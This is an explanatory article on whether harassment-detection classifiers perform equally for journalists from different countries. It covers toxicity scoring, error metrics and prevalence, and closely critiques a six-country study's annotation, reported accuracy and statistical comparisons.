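# Whether harassment-detection classifiers perform equally across journalists from different countries and political settings

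## How software sorts replies to journalists, and how its errors are counted

A harassment-detection classifier is a program that labels a message, usually as abusive or not abusive. Prominent journalists receive more replies on social media than they could read, and classifiers do some of the sorting. Platforms and newsrooms use them to hide abusive replies or send them to a moderator. Researchers use them to measure how much abuse journalists receive, and press-freedom organisations use them to document campaigns against particular reporters.

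Harassment-detection classifiers miss some abuse and flag some harmless replies. How often they make each mistake depends on the software and on the replies, which differ in language, slang and political context between a journalist in Helsinki and one in Lahore. A classifier that performs well in one country may therefore do worse in another. To test whether it does, researchers need to be careful about how they define "abusive" and how they count the errors.

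### From a reply to a decision

The simplest classifiers use only the text of the reply. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. It scores only the first 501 characters of a reply and receives no information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what it answers. Jigsaw has announced that it will close the service on 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). After that, nobody will be able to rerun the studies that relied on it.

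Other classifiers use more than the reply itself. In *The Chilling*, a study of journalists from six countries, Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025) gave their model each reply along with the post it answered, its position in the conversation, its Perspective score and metadata such as language, time of posting and number of likes. Context matters because many replies are ambiguous on their own. For example, "You should be next" is a compliment under a post about a colleague's prize but a threat under a post about a colleague's murder. *Context Matters* (2025) compared four classification models on pairs of tweets and found that features from the parent tweet (the one that the reply answers) substantially improved the detection of abusive replies.

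Context changes human judgement as well. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a study in which annotators relabelled 8,000 tweets after reading the preceding thread, and the share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%. In the experiments of *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), human raters who saw the parent post tied a reply's toxicity more closely to the parent's, while language models tied it less closely. One of the models, Qwen, flagged 27% of toxic replies to civil posts but only 17% of toxic replies to toxic posts. If that pattern holds for replies to journalists, a filter of this kind would miss a larger share of the abuse in hostile threads than in civil ones.

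Most classifiers learn from thousands of messages that human annotators have labelled by class. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output for each message with the label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference. For Perspective, between three and ten people rated each training comment, and the comments came from sources such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, according to Wang and colleagues. The finished model reproduces its annotators' judgements, including their mistakes. Developers test it on labelled messages that they kept out of training.

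The software usually outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a reply counts as abusive. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a page of documentation for an older version of its newsroom comment software, gives a default of 0.8 on Perspective's scale. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the second version still exceeds the threshold, the software holds it for a moderator. Researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without reporting it, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object to the comment, or that 80% of comments with that score are toxic.

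A large language model can do the same job from a written instruction, a method called zero-shot prompting when the instruction contains no labelled examples. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), which deals with Urdu in Latin script, uses a prompt that tells the model to answer 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for any other. When a model returns only a label, developers have no threshold to adjust, so they adjust the wording of the prompt instead. Training on labelled examples still helps. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model with four billion parameters scored 59.8 on a misogyny dataset with prompting alone and 81.0 after training. It reached 78.4 even when the developers trained it only on other datasets. Models also err in different directions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Flan-T5 flagged too little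 and GPT-3.5 too much, though both models are now several generations old.

### Harassment, hate speech, toxicity and criticism

The labels depend on a definition of harassment, and researchers do not agree on one. *Journalists & Online Abuse* (2026), by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a policy research centre, defines online harassment as using technology to bully, threaten or aggressively target someone. Harassment is conduct towards a person, and the individual messages can be mild. *Newsroom Best Practices for Addressing Online Violence against Journalists* (Trionfi and Luque, 2019), a study for the International Press Institute, quotes a message that a journalist received during a wave of insults: "you recently gave birth, how is your son?" The message contains no rude word, so a program that scores it in isolation has little evidence of harassment.

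Hate speech is narrower in one respect, because it requires a link to identity. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, define it as speech that attacks people, or promotes hate towards them, because of actual or perceived traits such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Much of the hostility journalists receive has no such link. Peña-Fernández, Peña-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Shooting the Messenger?*, examined 60,684 replies to Spanish journalists and media outlets around the general election of July 2023. Among the hostile replies aimed at least partly at journalists or outlets, 47% expressed political hatred, 33% were generic insults, 7% expressed racial hatred and 6% were sexist. Even a perfect classifier for identity-based hate would have missed most of these replies.

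Toxicity is a property of a comment's wording. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A reply can be toxic without harassing the journalist it answers. About a third of the hostile replies in the Spanish data attacked third parties, such as politicians. Whether to classify these replies as abusive depends on the purpose. A filter for a journalist's feed might reasonably hide them, but a count of attacks on the press should exclude them.

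Harsh criticism is the hardest category to separate from harassment. A free press has to tolerate readers who write that a story is dishonest and that the reporter should be ashamed of it. PEN America's *About this Field Manual*, part of a guide to online harassment, describes the boundary between harassment and combative but legitimate debate as sometimes murky. The law doesn't settle the matter either, since Trionfi and Luque point out that insulting a public figure is generally protected speech.

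Datasets reflect this variety. Those Yin and Zubiaga listed in 2021 had target classes including "racism", "hateful", "offensive", "toxic", "attacking" and "misogynous". In 2025, Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues were still reconciling the schemes of 18 datasets in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*. Two classifiers with equal scores may therefore be good at different tasks.

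### Counting the errors

Suppose that annotators label 10,000 replies to a journalist and call 1,260 of them abusive. A classifier then sorts the same replies. A table that sets its decisions against the labels is a confusion matrix (the numbers here are invented):

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: abusive | 1,008 | 252 | 1,260 |
| Label: harmless | 437 | 8,303 | 8,740 |
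| Total | 1,445 | 8,555 | 10,000 |

All the common measures come from these cells.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all replies in the right class | (1,008 + 8,303) ÷ 10,000 | 93.1% |
| Recall | Share of abusive replies that the classifier catches | 1,008 ÷ 1,260 | 80.0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged replies that are abusive | 1,008 ÷ 1,445 | 69.8% |
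| False positive rate | Share of harmless replies that the classifier flags | 437 ÷ 8,740 | 5.0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.698 × 0.800 ÷ (0.698 + 0.800) | 0.75 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. A classifier with a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.55. The harmless class has its own F1, which is 0.96 here. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, 0.85 here, so the small abusive class counts as much as the large harmless one.

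All of these figures are for a single threshold. Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, and average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Ranking replies at random gives an average precision about equal to the prevalence, the share of all replies that are truly abusive. The prevalence in the example is 0.126, so an average precision of 0.3 would be modest here but impressive where abuse is rare.

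Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread, because a program that flagged nothing would still be right about 87.4% of the replies in the example. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 4 Scout to find harassment in Instagram messages that teenagers had received, giving it the fifty preceding messages as context. It caught 24 of 40 harassing messages and wrongly flagged 109 of 7,485 harmless ones. Its recall was 60% and its precision 18%, yet its accuracy was 98%. Flagging nothing would have raised the accuracy to 99.5%. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same labelled messages they used to report results, so performance on new messages could well be lower.

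A confusion matrix counts a classifier's errors by comparing its output with the annotators' labels, which are assumed to be correct. In the Instagram study, two annotators agreed on 97.2% of messages, but nearly all of those were plainly harmless. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.11. Some of the classifier's recorded errors may therefore be messages on which people disagree.

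### Why precision depends on how much abuse there is

Recall concerns only the abusive replies and the false positive rate only the harmless ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it changes with their relative size. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*:

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table keeps recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, and changes only the prevalence among 10,000 replies.

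| Prevalence | Abusive replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | 1,008 | 437 | 70% | 93.1% | 0.75 |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 94.7% | 0.38 |
| 0.29% | 23 | 499 | 4% | 95.0% | 0.08 |

When abuse is less common, the same classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, can fall from 70% to 25% even as its accuracy improves slightly. A gap in precision between two countries therefore doesn't prove that the software handles one country's language worse, because one group of journalists may receive less abuse.

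These prevalences are realistic. In the six-country study, 12.6% of replies counted as attacks. Peña-Fernández and colleagues found harassment or hate in 2.42% of the Spanish replies. They ran an automatic classifier on English translations and corrected its output by hand, so their count may leave out abuse that the classifier missed. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. That study counted only hate speech and covered tweets of every kind, so the three percentages do not show which groups of people are treated worse.

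Raising the threshold restores some precision but lowers recall. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which the hate speech detectors they tested had both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the errors came from posts that were offensive but did not target a protected group. The scores were still useful for ranking tweets for human review, since about half of the hateful ones fell within the top 3.2%.

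### Why performance might differ by country

Recall and the false positive rate can also differ between countries. Language is the most obvious cause. Perspective API lists 18 languages, including Polish, Swedish and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), but not Finnish or Urdu. Even within a language the software covers, insults vary from place to place. In the Spanish election data, for example, people used "rojo", the ordinary word for red, as a political slur.

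The subjects that provoke abuse also differ by country. Trionfi and Luque, writing for the International Press Institute, drew on interviews in 45 newsrooms in Finland, Germany, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom between April and December 2018. Journalists in every country except Spain named migration as a trigger for sustained harassment. Other subjects that set off attacks were the conflict between Russia and Ukraine (Finland and Poland), abortion (Poland), the far right (Germany and Finland) and Catalan independence (Spain). Stories that readers took to favour feminism or LGBTQ+ rights drew hostility in all five countries. The study relied on journalists' own accounts and did not test software, but its findings suggest that a classifier may flag calm replies about migrants and miss insults about Catalonia if most of the abuse in its training data concerns migration.

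Organised campaigns are another source of difference, and CNTI notes that governments orchestrate or endorse some of them. Trionfi and Luque describe a pattern in which a politician or other influential figure singles out a journalist, close allies repeat the message, and then followers and newly created anonymous accounts spread it further. The prevalence of harassment can jump within hours, which raises the precision of an unchanged classifier. The accounts may also repeat a slogan that isn't in the training data, and a classifier that misjudges the slogan then misses thousands of replies.

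## The test on thirteen journalists from six countries

Wang and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have published a harassment classifier's results broken down by the journalist's country. Their model classified Twitter (now X) replies to thirteen women journalists from six countries. They report accuracy between 81% and 83% for every country and call the variation minimal. The comparison is a side result in a small appendix table, and the paper is mostly about how attackers coordinate and how journalists react. Several details that would help in judging the comparison are missing or inconsistent.

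### The journalists

The researchers looked for women journalists listed on Wikipedia who communicate in English, had at least 11,000 followers and were active between 2018 and 2022. They favoured those who often report on controversial subjects and receive many toxic replies. The sample has five journalists from China, three from India, two from the UK and one each from the US, Pakistan and Lebanon. Their employers include *The New Yorker*, *The Economist* and *The New York Times*.

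The data contain 3,080,699 tweets, counting both the journalists' own posts and the replies. One journalist received 747,776 replies and another only 379, and the number of conversations per journalist ranges from 16 to 4,679.

It is not clear what "from China" means here. Wang and colleagues describe the thirteen as women whom news reports had identified as targets, and they link to *Smart Asian women are the new targets of CCP global online repression*, an article by researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The article is about women of Asian descent who work for major Western outlets and were targeted in a campaign of abuse that the institute attributes to a network linked to the Chinese government. Many of these women have never held Chinese citizenship. The headline of Axios' *China-linked Twitter harassment targets female Asian journalists outside China*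 (2022) also places them outside the country. If the five Chinese journalists in the sample have similar backgrounds, their row in the table covers abuse of reporters abroad, and we can perhaps learn little from it about journalists who live and publish in China.

Language is a related problem. ASPI found abuse in English and Mandarin, and journalists from India, Pakistan and Lebanon presumably receive replies in several languages. Wang and colleagues gave their model the language of each reply, but they do not report how many replies were in each language or how they obtained toxicity scores for languages Perspective does not cover, such as Urdu. All thirteen women write in English for an international audience, so the sample leaves out reporters who work only in a local language.

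### The labels

Two annotators sorted replies into three classes: attackers, supporters and bystanders. Broadly, an attacker is toxic towards the journalist, a supporter is civil and agrees with her, and a bystander is anyone else. The classes apply to individual replies, so one person can be a supporter early in a conversation and an attacker later.

The bystander class can include a rude reply if its author is insulting another commenter. It can also include friendly replies, such as "Dead on. Now I'll never get it out of my head", which the annotators put there because it did not address the journalist.

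The written rules leave the class of some replies unclear. A toxic reply on the topic of the post counts as an attack, but a toxic reply that does not target the journalist counts as a bystander's. If two readers argue about the post's topic and one calls the other an idiot, that reply fits both descriptions. Civil disagreement is also hard to classify. Wang and colleagues first describe attackers as people who oppose the journalist's viewpoint, but their annotation rules require an attacker's reply to be toxic. A reply such as "your figures are out of date" therefore presumably goes in the bystander class, along with all other replies that don't fit another class.

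The annotators first read many of each journalist's posts to learn her views. They then drew whole conversations of "suitable lengths" at random and labelled every reply in them, about 5,000 per journalist. One journalist had only 379 replies, so the total is probably no more than about 60,000 labels, or 2% of the data.

Both annotators independently labelled the same first 5,000 replies. They agreed on 70% and differed on about 1,500. They discussed the differences, refined the criteria until they agreed on everything, and then labelled the remaining replies individually. The final agreement of 100% came from that discussion, so it does not measure how consistently they would have labelled new replies. Wang and colleagues report no second independent check. They also concede that the annotators could not identify all the sarcasm, and they say nothing about the annotators' nationalities or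 languages.

Some of that 70% would have occurred by chance, so Cohen's kappa is more informative. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives its general form as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues do not report a kappa, but their class shares allow an estimate. They give 12.6% attackers, 55.0% bystanders and 26.7% supporters. These add up to only 94.3%, so the calculation needs rescaled shares of 13.4%, 58.3% and 28.3%. If both annotators used the classes in these proportions, then

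*p*ₑ = 0.134² + 0.583² + 0.283² = 0.438

κ = (0.70 − 0.438) ÷ (1 − 0.438) = 0.47

The widely used Landis and Koch scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses the scale, calls the categories arbitrary. The estimate also assumes that the first 5,000 replies had roughly the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

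The missing 5.7% may be the journalists' own replies, since an analysis in the appendix uses "journalist" as a fourth label. Treating them as a fourth class would raise the estimated kappa slightly, to 0.51. Either way, the annotators often disagreed before their discussion, and one person then decided most of the labels the researchers used to evaluate the model.

### How the model works

The model, ConvTreeTrans, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It operates on the replies in a conversation rather than the words in a text.

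The researchers represent each conversation as a tree, with the journalist's post as the root, direct replies branching from it, and further replies branching from those. The tree's shape can be a clue to abuse. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) studied 1.18 million Twitter conversations around American news outlets and election candidates. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, toxic conversations tended to have larger, wider and deeper trees.

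The model's features for each reply include its Perspective score, metadata such as likes and views, its topic, whether it contains a link, and how similar it is to the journalist's post. Likes and views take time to accumulate, so a filter that classified replies on arrival would have less information than the model had in this test.

The listed features do not include the reply's wording, so apart from the topic and the similarity measures, ConvTreeTrans depends on Perspective for information about what a reply contains. If Perspective gives a local insult a low score, the model has only indirect clues, such as the reply's place in the thread, with which to correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may miss cultural and contextual nuances.

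Perspective's scores also changed over time because its developers retrained it, and they did not publish version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A classifier trained on scores from one version might therefore perform differently with scores from another.

The next step is to describe where each reply sits in the tree. The model uses three coordinates: the reply's order among the answers to the same message, its level in the tree, and the number of answers to that message. Suppose that a post receives three direct replies. Counting the root as level 1, the second reply to arrive has the coordinates (2, 2, 3). If that reply receives a single answer, the answer has the coordinates (1, 3, 1). Its full address lists every step from the root:

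(1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 3), (1, 3, 1)

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Tree Transformer for Code Representation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) developed this scheme for computer programs, which also have a tree structure. The original version used only the order and number of siblings, and Wang and colleagues added the level.

The model turns each address into a global position vector, *p*, which represents the whole path from the root to the reply. It also computes a local vector, *r*, for each reply and the message it answers. For two messages with no direct link, the local vector is zero.

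These vectors help to determine how much each reply in a conversation influences the model's representation of another. Without the scaling factor and the matrices that the model learns in training, the attention score between replies *i* and *j* is

α*ᵢⱼ* = *xᵢ*·*xⱼ* + *pᵢ*·*pⱼ* + (*xᵢ*·*rᵢⱼ* + *rⱼᵢ*·*xⱼ*)

where *x* stands for a reply's features. The term *xᵢ*·*xⱼ* compares the features of the two replies, *pᵢ*·*pⱼ* compares their paths from the root, and the terms in brackets take account of whether one answers the other. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to combine information from the whole conversation. As a result, it can represent a brief reply differently in a thread full of attacks than in a friendly one. Two further layers turn the representation into a probability for each class.

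Bystanders make up more than half of the replies, so a model could score well by favouring that class. To prevent this, the researchers trained the model on fewer examples from the larger classes (undersampling). They also cut conversations off at a depth of 20 replies. During training, the model also learned to predict who answers whom from topics, users' interests and timing, and the researchers used the results to study coordination.

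They tested the classifier with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the labelled data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until they had tested on each part once. They do not state whether they divided the data by reply, by conversation or by journalist. Unless they kept each journalist's replies together, the scores measure performance on new replies to journalists already in the training data, not performance in an unfamiliar country.

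Copies of the same message may also have made the test easier. One user in the data posted an identical insult six times in less than three minutes, and two other accounts posted the same sentence on the same day. If one copy was in the training data and another in the test data, the model had an advantage it would not have against a new campaign.

### Comparison with other models

Wang and colleagues compared ConvTreeTrans with three existing models and with three reduced versions of itself.

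| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTreeTrans | 0.8215 | 0.8363 | 0.8288 |
| ConvTreeTrans without the local path | 0.7895 | 0.8031 | 0.7962 |
| TreeTransformer | 0.7876 | 0.8015 | 0.7944 |
| ConvTreeTrans without the global path | 0.7677 | 0.7938 | 0.7805 |
| ConvTreeTrans without any position information | 0.7370 | 0.7395 | 0.7417 |
| AMDN-HAGE | 0.5382 | 0.5719 | 0.5545 |
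| Transformer Hawkes Process | 0.4679 | 0.4815 | 0.4746 |

The two weakest models were designed for other tasks. *Transformer Hawkes Process* (2020) presents a method for modelling when events occur. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces AMDN-HAGE, which finds coordinated accounts without labelled examples, using only account identifiers and posting times. Wang and colleagues suggest that both did poorly because they cannot represent conversation trees. A simpler explanation is that neither was built to use the content of a reply. If the test data had the reported class shares, a program that labelled every reply as a bystander's would be right 55% of the time, which is better than the reported accuracy of either model.

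TreeTransformer, the model by Peng and colleagues, is a more useful comparison. ConvTreeTrans was 3.4 percentage points more accurate. Removing all position information from ConvTreeTrans lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points, so the structure of the conversation clearly helped. Even so, the features alone gave about 74% accuracy.

The researchers did not test the model without its Perspective toxicity score, so it is unclear how much of that performance depends on Perspective. They also did not compare the model with Perspective alone, or with a large language model or any other classifier that works directly from the text of the replies. Their results by country therefore apply to an unusual design, and text-based filters like those newsrooms use may behave differently.

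### The results by country

The appendix gives these scores for each country:

| Country | Journalists | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3 | 0.8265 | 0.8396 | 0.8329 |
| US | 1 | 0.8245 | 0.8383 | 0.8313 |
| Pakistan | 1 | 0.8219 | 0.8320 | 0.8283 |
| China | 5 | 0.8212 | 0.8358 | 0.8284 |
| UK | 2 | 0.8201 | 0.8277 | 0.8238 |
| Lebanon | 1 | 0.8123 | 0.8175 | 0.8148 |

India has the highest score in every column and Lebanon the lowest, with gaps of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, 2.2 in recall and 1.8 in F1. Wang and colleagues conclude that their approach is robust across diverse cultures. If the figures are correct, the model's overall performance did not drop sharply for any of the six groups, which is a meaningful result for a system that relies so heavily on one toxicity score. But three of the rows describe a single journalist each, so a difference between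 countries may only be a difference between people. The table also has no margins of error.

A more serious omission is that the table does not separate errors by class. Only about an eighth of replies come from attackers, so a model can score well overall and still miss many of the attacks. Wang and colleagues write that they considered the F1 for each class, but they publish only averages. Readers therefore cannot tell what share of the abuse the model caught for the Lebanese journalist, or how many harmless replies to the Indian journalists it labelled as attacks.

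A plot of the model's representations of users for three of the journalists hints at where its errors lie. Attackers and supporters formed separate clusters, but attackers overlapped with bystanders, and an abuse filter has to tell those two groups apart. The model also sometimes confused attackers with supporters. The researchers checked examples of users who seemed to switch between these two classes and found that the classifier had made a mistake, though they do not report how often this happened. The false positives and false negatives in the appendix don't help locate these errors, because they concern whether one post answers another, not whether a reply is abusive.

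The column headed "accuracy" may not contain accuracy at all. F1 should combine precision and recall, but in five of the six country rows it equals the harmonic mean of "accuracy" and recall, to within rounding. For Lebanon, the calculation is

2 × 0.8123 × 0.8175 ÷ (0.8123 + 0.8175) = 0.8149

and the reported F1 is 0.8148. Pakistan is the exception, with a calculated value of 0.8269 and a reported one of 0.8283. The same relationship holds for six of the seven models in the earlier comparison. It fails for the version without position information, whose F1 of 0.7417 is higher than both its "accuracy" and its recall.

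The column labelled accuracy most likely contains precision. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it. They may instead have calculated F1 from accuracy by mistake. If the column is precision, the paper contains no accuracy figure for any country, and the comparison with a program that labels everyone a bystander no longer holds.

Wang and colleagues write in a footnote that they plan to publish the code and data once the paper is accepted. With the labels and the model's outputs, other researchers could answer these questions by calculating recall and the false positive rate for attacks in each country.

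### Findings that rest on the classifier

After the test, the researchers used the model to classify the unlabelled replies, about 98% of the data, and examined how long journalists waited before posting again. The median gap was about 46 hours after a post that drew no attackers, and almost the same when attackers wrote fewer than 20% of the replies. When attackers wrote more than 80%, journalists typically waited about a day longer. Wang and colleagues interpret this longer delay as a sign of a chilling effect, in which abuse discourages journalists from speaking.

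The evidence for that interpretation is uneven. Posts with between 20% and 80% attackers fall into none of the three groups, and a post whose only reply is hostile counts as highly toxic. The paper also describes the same box plot in two incompatible ways, with slightly shorter gaps for highly toxic conversations in the text and longer ones in the caption. Wang and colleagues note that political events, editorial schedules and personal habits could also affect the timing. Most of the thirteen journalists tended to wait longer before posting after heavy abuse, but some seemed indifferent.

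Classifier errors could distort such findings differently for different journalists. If the model missed more attacks on one woman than on another, some conversations in which she was abused would be classed as non-toxic, and her reaction to abuse would look weaker than it was. The researchers also report that supporters become rarer and bystanders more common deeper in a conversation. Depth is one of the model's inputs, so the classifier may exaggerate a pattern it learned from the labelled replies.

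## What a table of accuracy by country can and cannot show

The model was 82.65% accurate for the three Indian journalists and 81.23% accurate for the Lebanese one. The 1.4-percentage-point gap could reflect the journalists' countries, their individual circumstances or chance in the sampling. Even with six similar accuracy scores, the amount of abuse the model missed could differ greatly.

Evaluators of other AI systems face the same problems when they score a system separately for each group of people, which is called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and account for everything else that could affect performance. It describes most well-known evaluations as exploratory. The six-country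 table is also exploratory, because Wang and colleagues stated no hypothesis about countries and did not control for other differences between the journalists.

### Sampling error

A test score is an estimate, and a different sample of replies would have produced a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as random draws from a much larger population. If a classifier is right about a share *p* of *n* independent items, the standard error of that share is

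SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If the column headed "accuracy" does contain accuracy, and each journalist contributed 5,000 labelled replies, then an accuracy of 82% for one journalist has a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.1 points, either way, from 80.9% to 83.1%. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy.

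To compare two countries, we combine their standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

India's three journalists have about 15,000 labels, which gives a standard error of 0.0031. Lebanon's one journalist has 5,000 labels, which gives a standard error of 0.0055. The standard error of the difference is 0.0063, so the accuracy gap of 0.0142 has a *z* score of 2.2. This exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so on this calculation the model was less accurate for the Lebanese journalist.

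The result depends on the assumed number of labels. One of the thirteen journalists received only 379 replies, and Wang and colleagues do not identify her country. If she is the Lebanese journalist, the interval for Lebanon's accuracy is about 3.9 points either way and *z* falls to 0.7.

### Replies come in conversations

The formula also assumes that each reply is an independent draw, but the annotators sampled whole conversations. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated. For instance, if the model misinterprets a running joke, it may misclassify every reply that continues it, especially since it uses the rest of the conversation to classify each reply. Twenty replies from one conversation therefore provide less information about the model's accuracy than twenty replies from separate conversations.

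*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that whether to adjust standard errors depends on how the study was designed. For example, an adjustment is needed when researchers first sample clusters and then sample units within them. The sampling here was close to that, with conversations as the clusters.

A common adjustment is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives as

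design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the average number of items in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so 5,000 replies are worth about 2,560 independent ones.

Wang and colleagues do not report the average length of the labelled conversations or the correlation of errors within them, so the next table covers several possible values.

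| Replies per conversation | Correlation of errors | Design effect | 95% margin for one journalist | *z*, India against Lebanon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 1.00 | ±1.1 points | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | ±1.5 points | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.80 | ±2.3 points | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | ±2.6 points | 0.9 |

Even the mildest clustering in the table makes the gap between India and Lebanon statistically insignificant, and larger design effects occur in practice. Miller calculated standard errors for three language-model tests in which related questions came in groups. Allowing for the groups multiplied the standard errors by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. The largest increase corresponds to a design effect of about nine.

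These corrections work best with many clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, can be misleading with fewer than a few hundred data points, and that clustering causes further problems. One journalist in the six-country data had only 16 conversations. Even if these contain many replies, they are weak evidence of how the model handles new conversations with her.

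### Fifteen comparisons

India and Lebanon also have the highest and lowest of the six scores. Six countries form 15 pairs, and picking the most extreme pair after seeing the results makes a large gap more likely. If the model were equally accurate for all six, the chance of at least one "significant" pair would be more than one in three, rather than the one in twenty for a single pair chosen in advance.

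The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it to compare medical models' performance across many patient groups. For 15 comparisons, the error rate for each falls from 0.05 to 0.0033, and the difference between two countries needs a *z* of about 2.9 to count as significant. The difference between India and Lebanon falls short of that even if every reply is independent. Under the same generous assumption, a single test of whether all six accuracies are equal also finds no significant difference, with a *p*-value of about 0.33.

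Chance also inflates summaries of how much performance varies. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, including the gap between the best and worst group, and found that all of them overstate the true variation on average. The reason is that random error pushes some groups up and others down, which spreads the scores out even when the true values are identical. For one summary, the variance, the correction is simple:

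true variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

The six country scores have a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Subtracting the sampling error expected from 5,000 independent replies per journalist reduces that to about 0.2 points. With a design effect of 1.95, sampling error would account for the entire spread.

Lum and colleagues show that correcting for sampling error can change a conclusion. They trained a model to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners it identified appeared to vary by race and by age. With it, and after also allowing for the extra error introduced by their method of calculating intervals, they could no longer rule out zero variation.

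If the figures in the six-country study are correct, the model's accuracy varied little across these six sets of replies, which supports part of what Wang and colleagues concluded. The figures don't show whether accuracy varies little across countries, and more replies from the same thirteen women wouldn't show this either.

### Country or person

The data for the United States, Pakistan and Lebanon come from one woman per country. Suppose the Lebanese journalist mostly covers a war and the American mostly reviews books. Any difference in accuracy could then come from their subjects, the languages of the replies they receive, the size of their audiences or their countries. These data cannot separate the explanations because country and person always change together, a problem statisticians call confounding.

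Barocas and colleagues point out that if everyone who wears glasses in a face-recognition system's test photographs is also badly lit, no analysis can establish whether glasses or lighting causes the errors. They also describe a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. The institute noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between groups, which may have caused the disparity.

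Evaluators can reduce confounding by holding other factors constant, for example by comparing only political reporters who receive most of their replies in English. But the result applies only to such reporters, and a weakness in Urdu or Arabic would go unnoticed. Evaluators can instead recruit several kinds of journalist in every country and record what they cover, the languages of their replies and their follower counts. Barocas and colleagues consider this approach more conclusive, though it needs much more data.

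An average over several journalists can also hide poor accuracy for one of them. China's score of 82.1% is an average for five women. If the model were 84% accurate for four of them and 75% accurate for the fifth, the average would be about the same. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates how easily an overall test can miss a problem of this kind. In its example, a system fails in 2% of ordinary cases but in 15% of cases from a small group, three times the permitted rate. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the system still passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. It passes an audit of 1,600 almost every time, because a larger sample measures the overall failure rate more precisely and that rate is acceptable.

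### Whose country, and which politics

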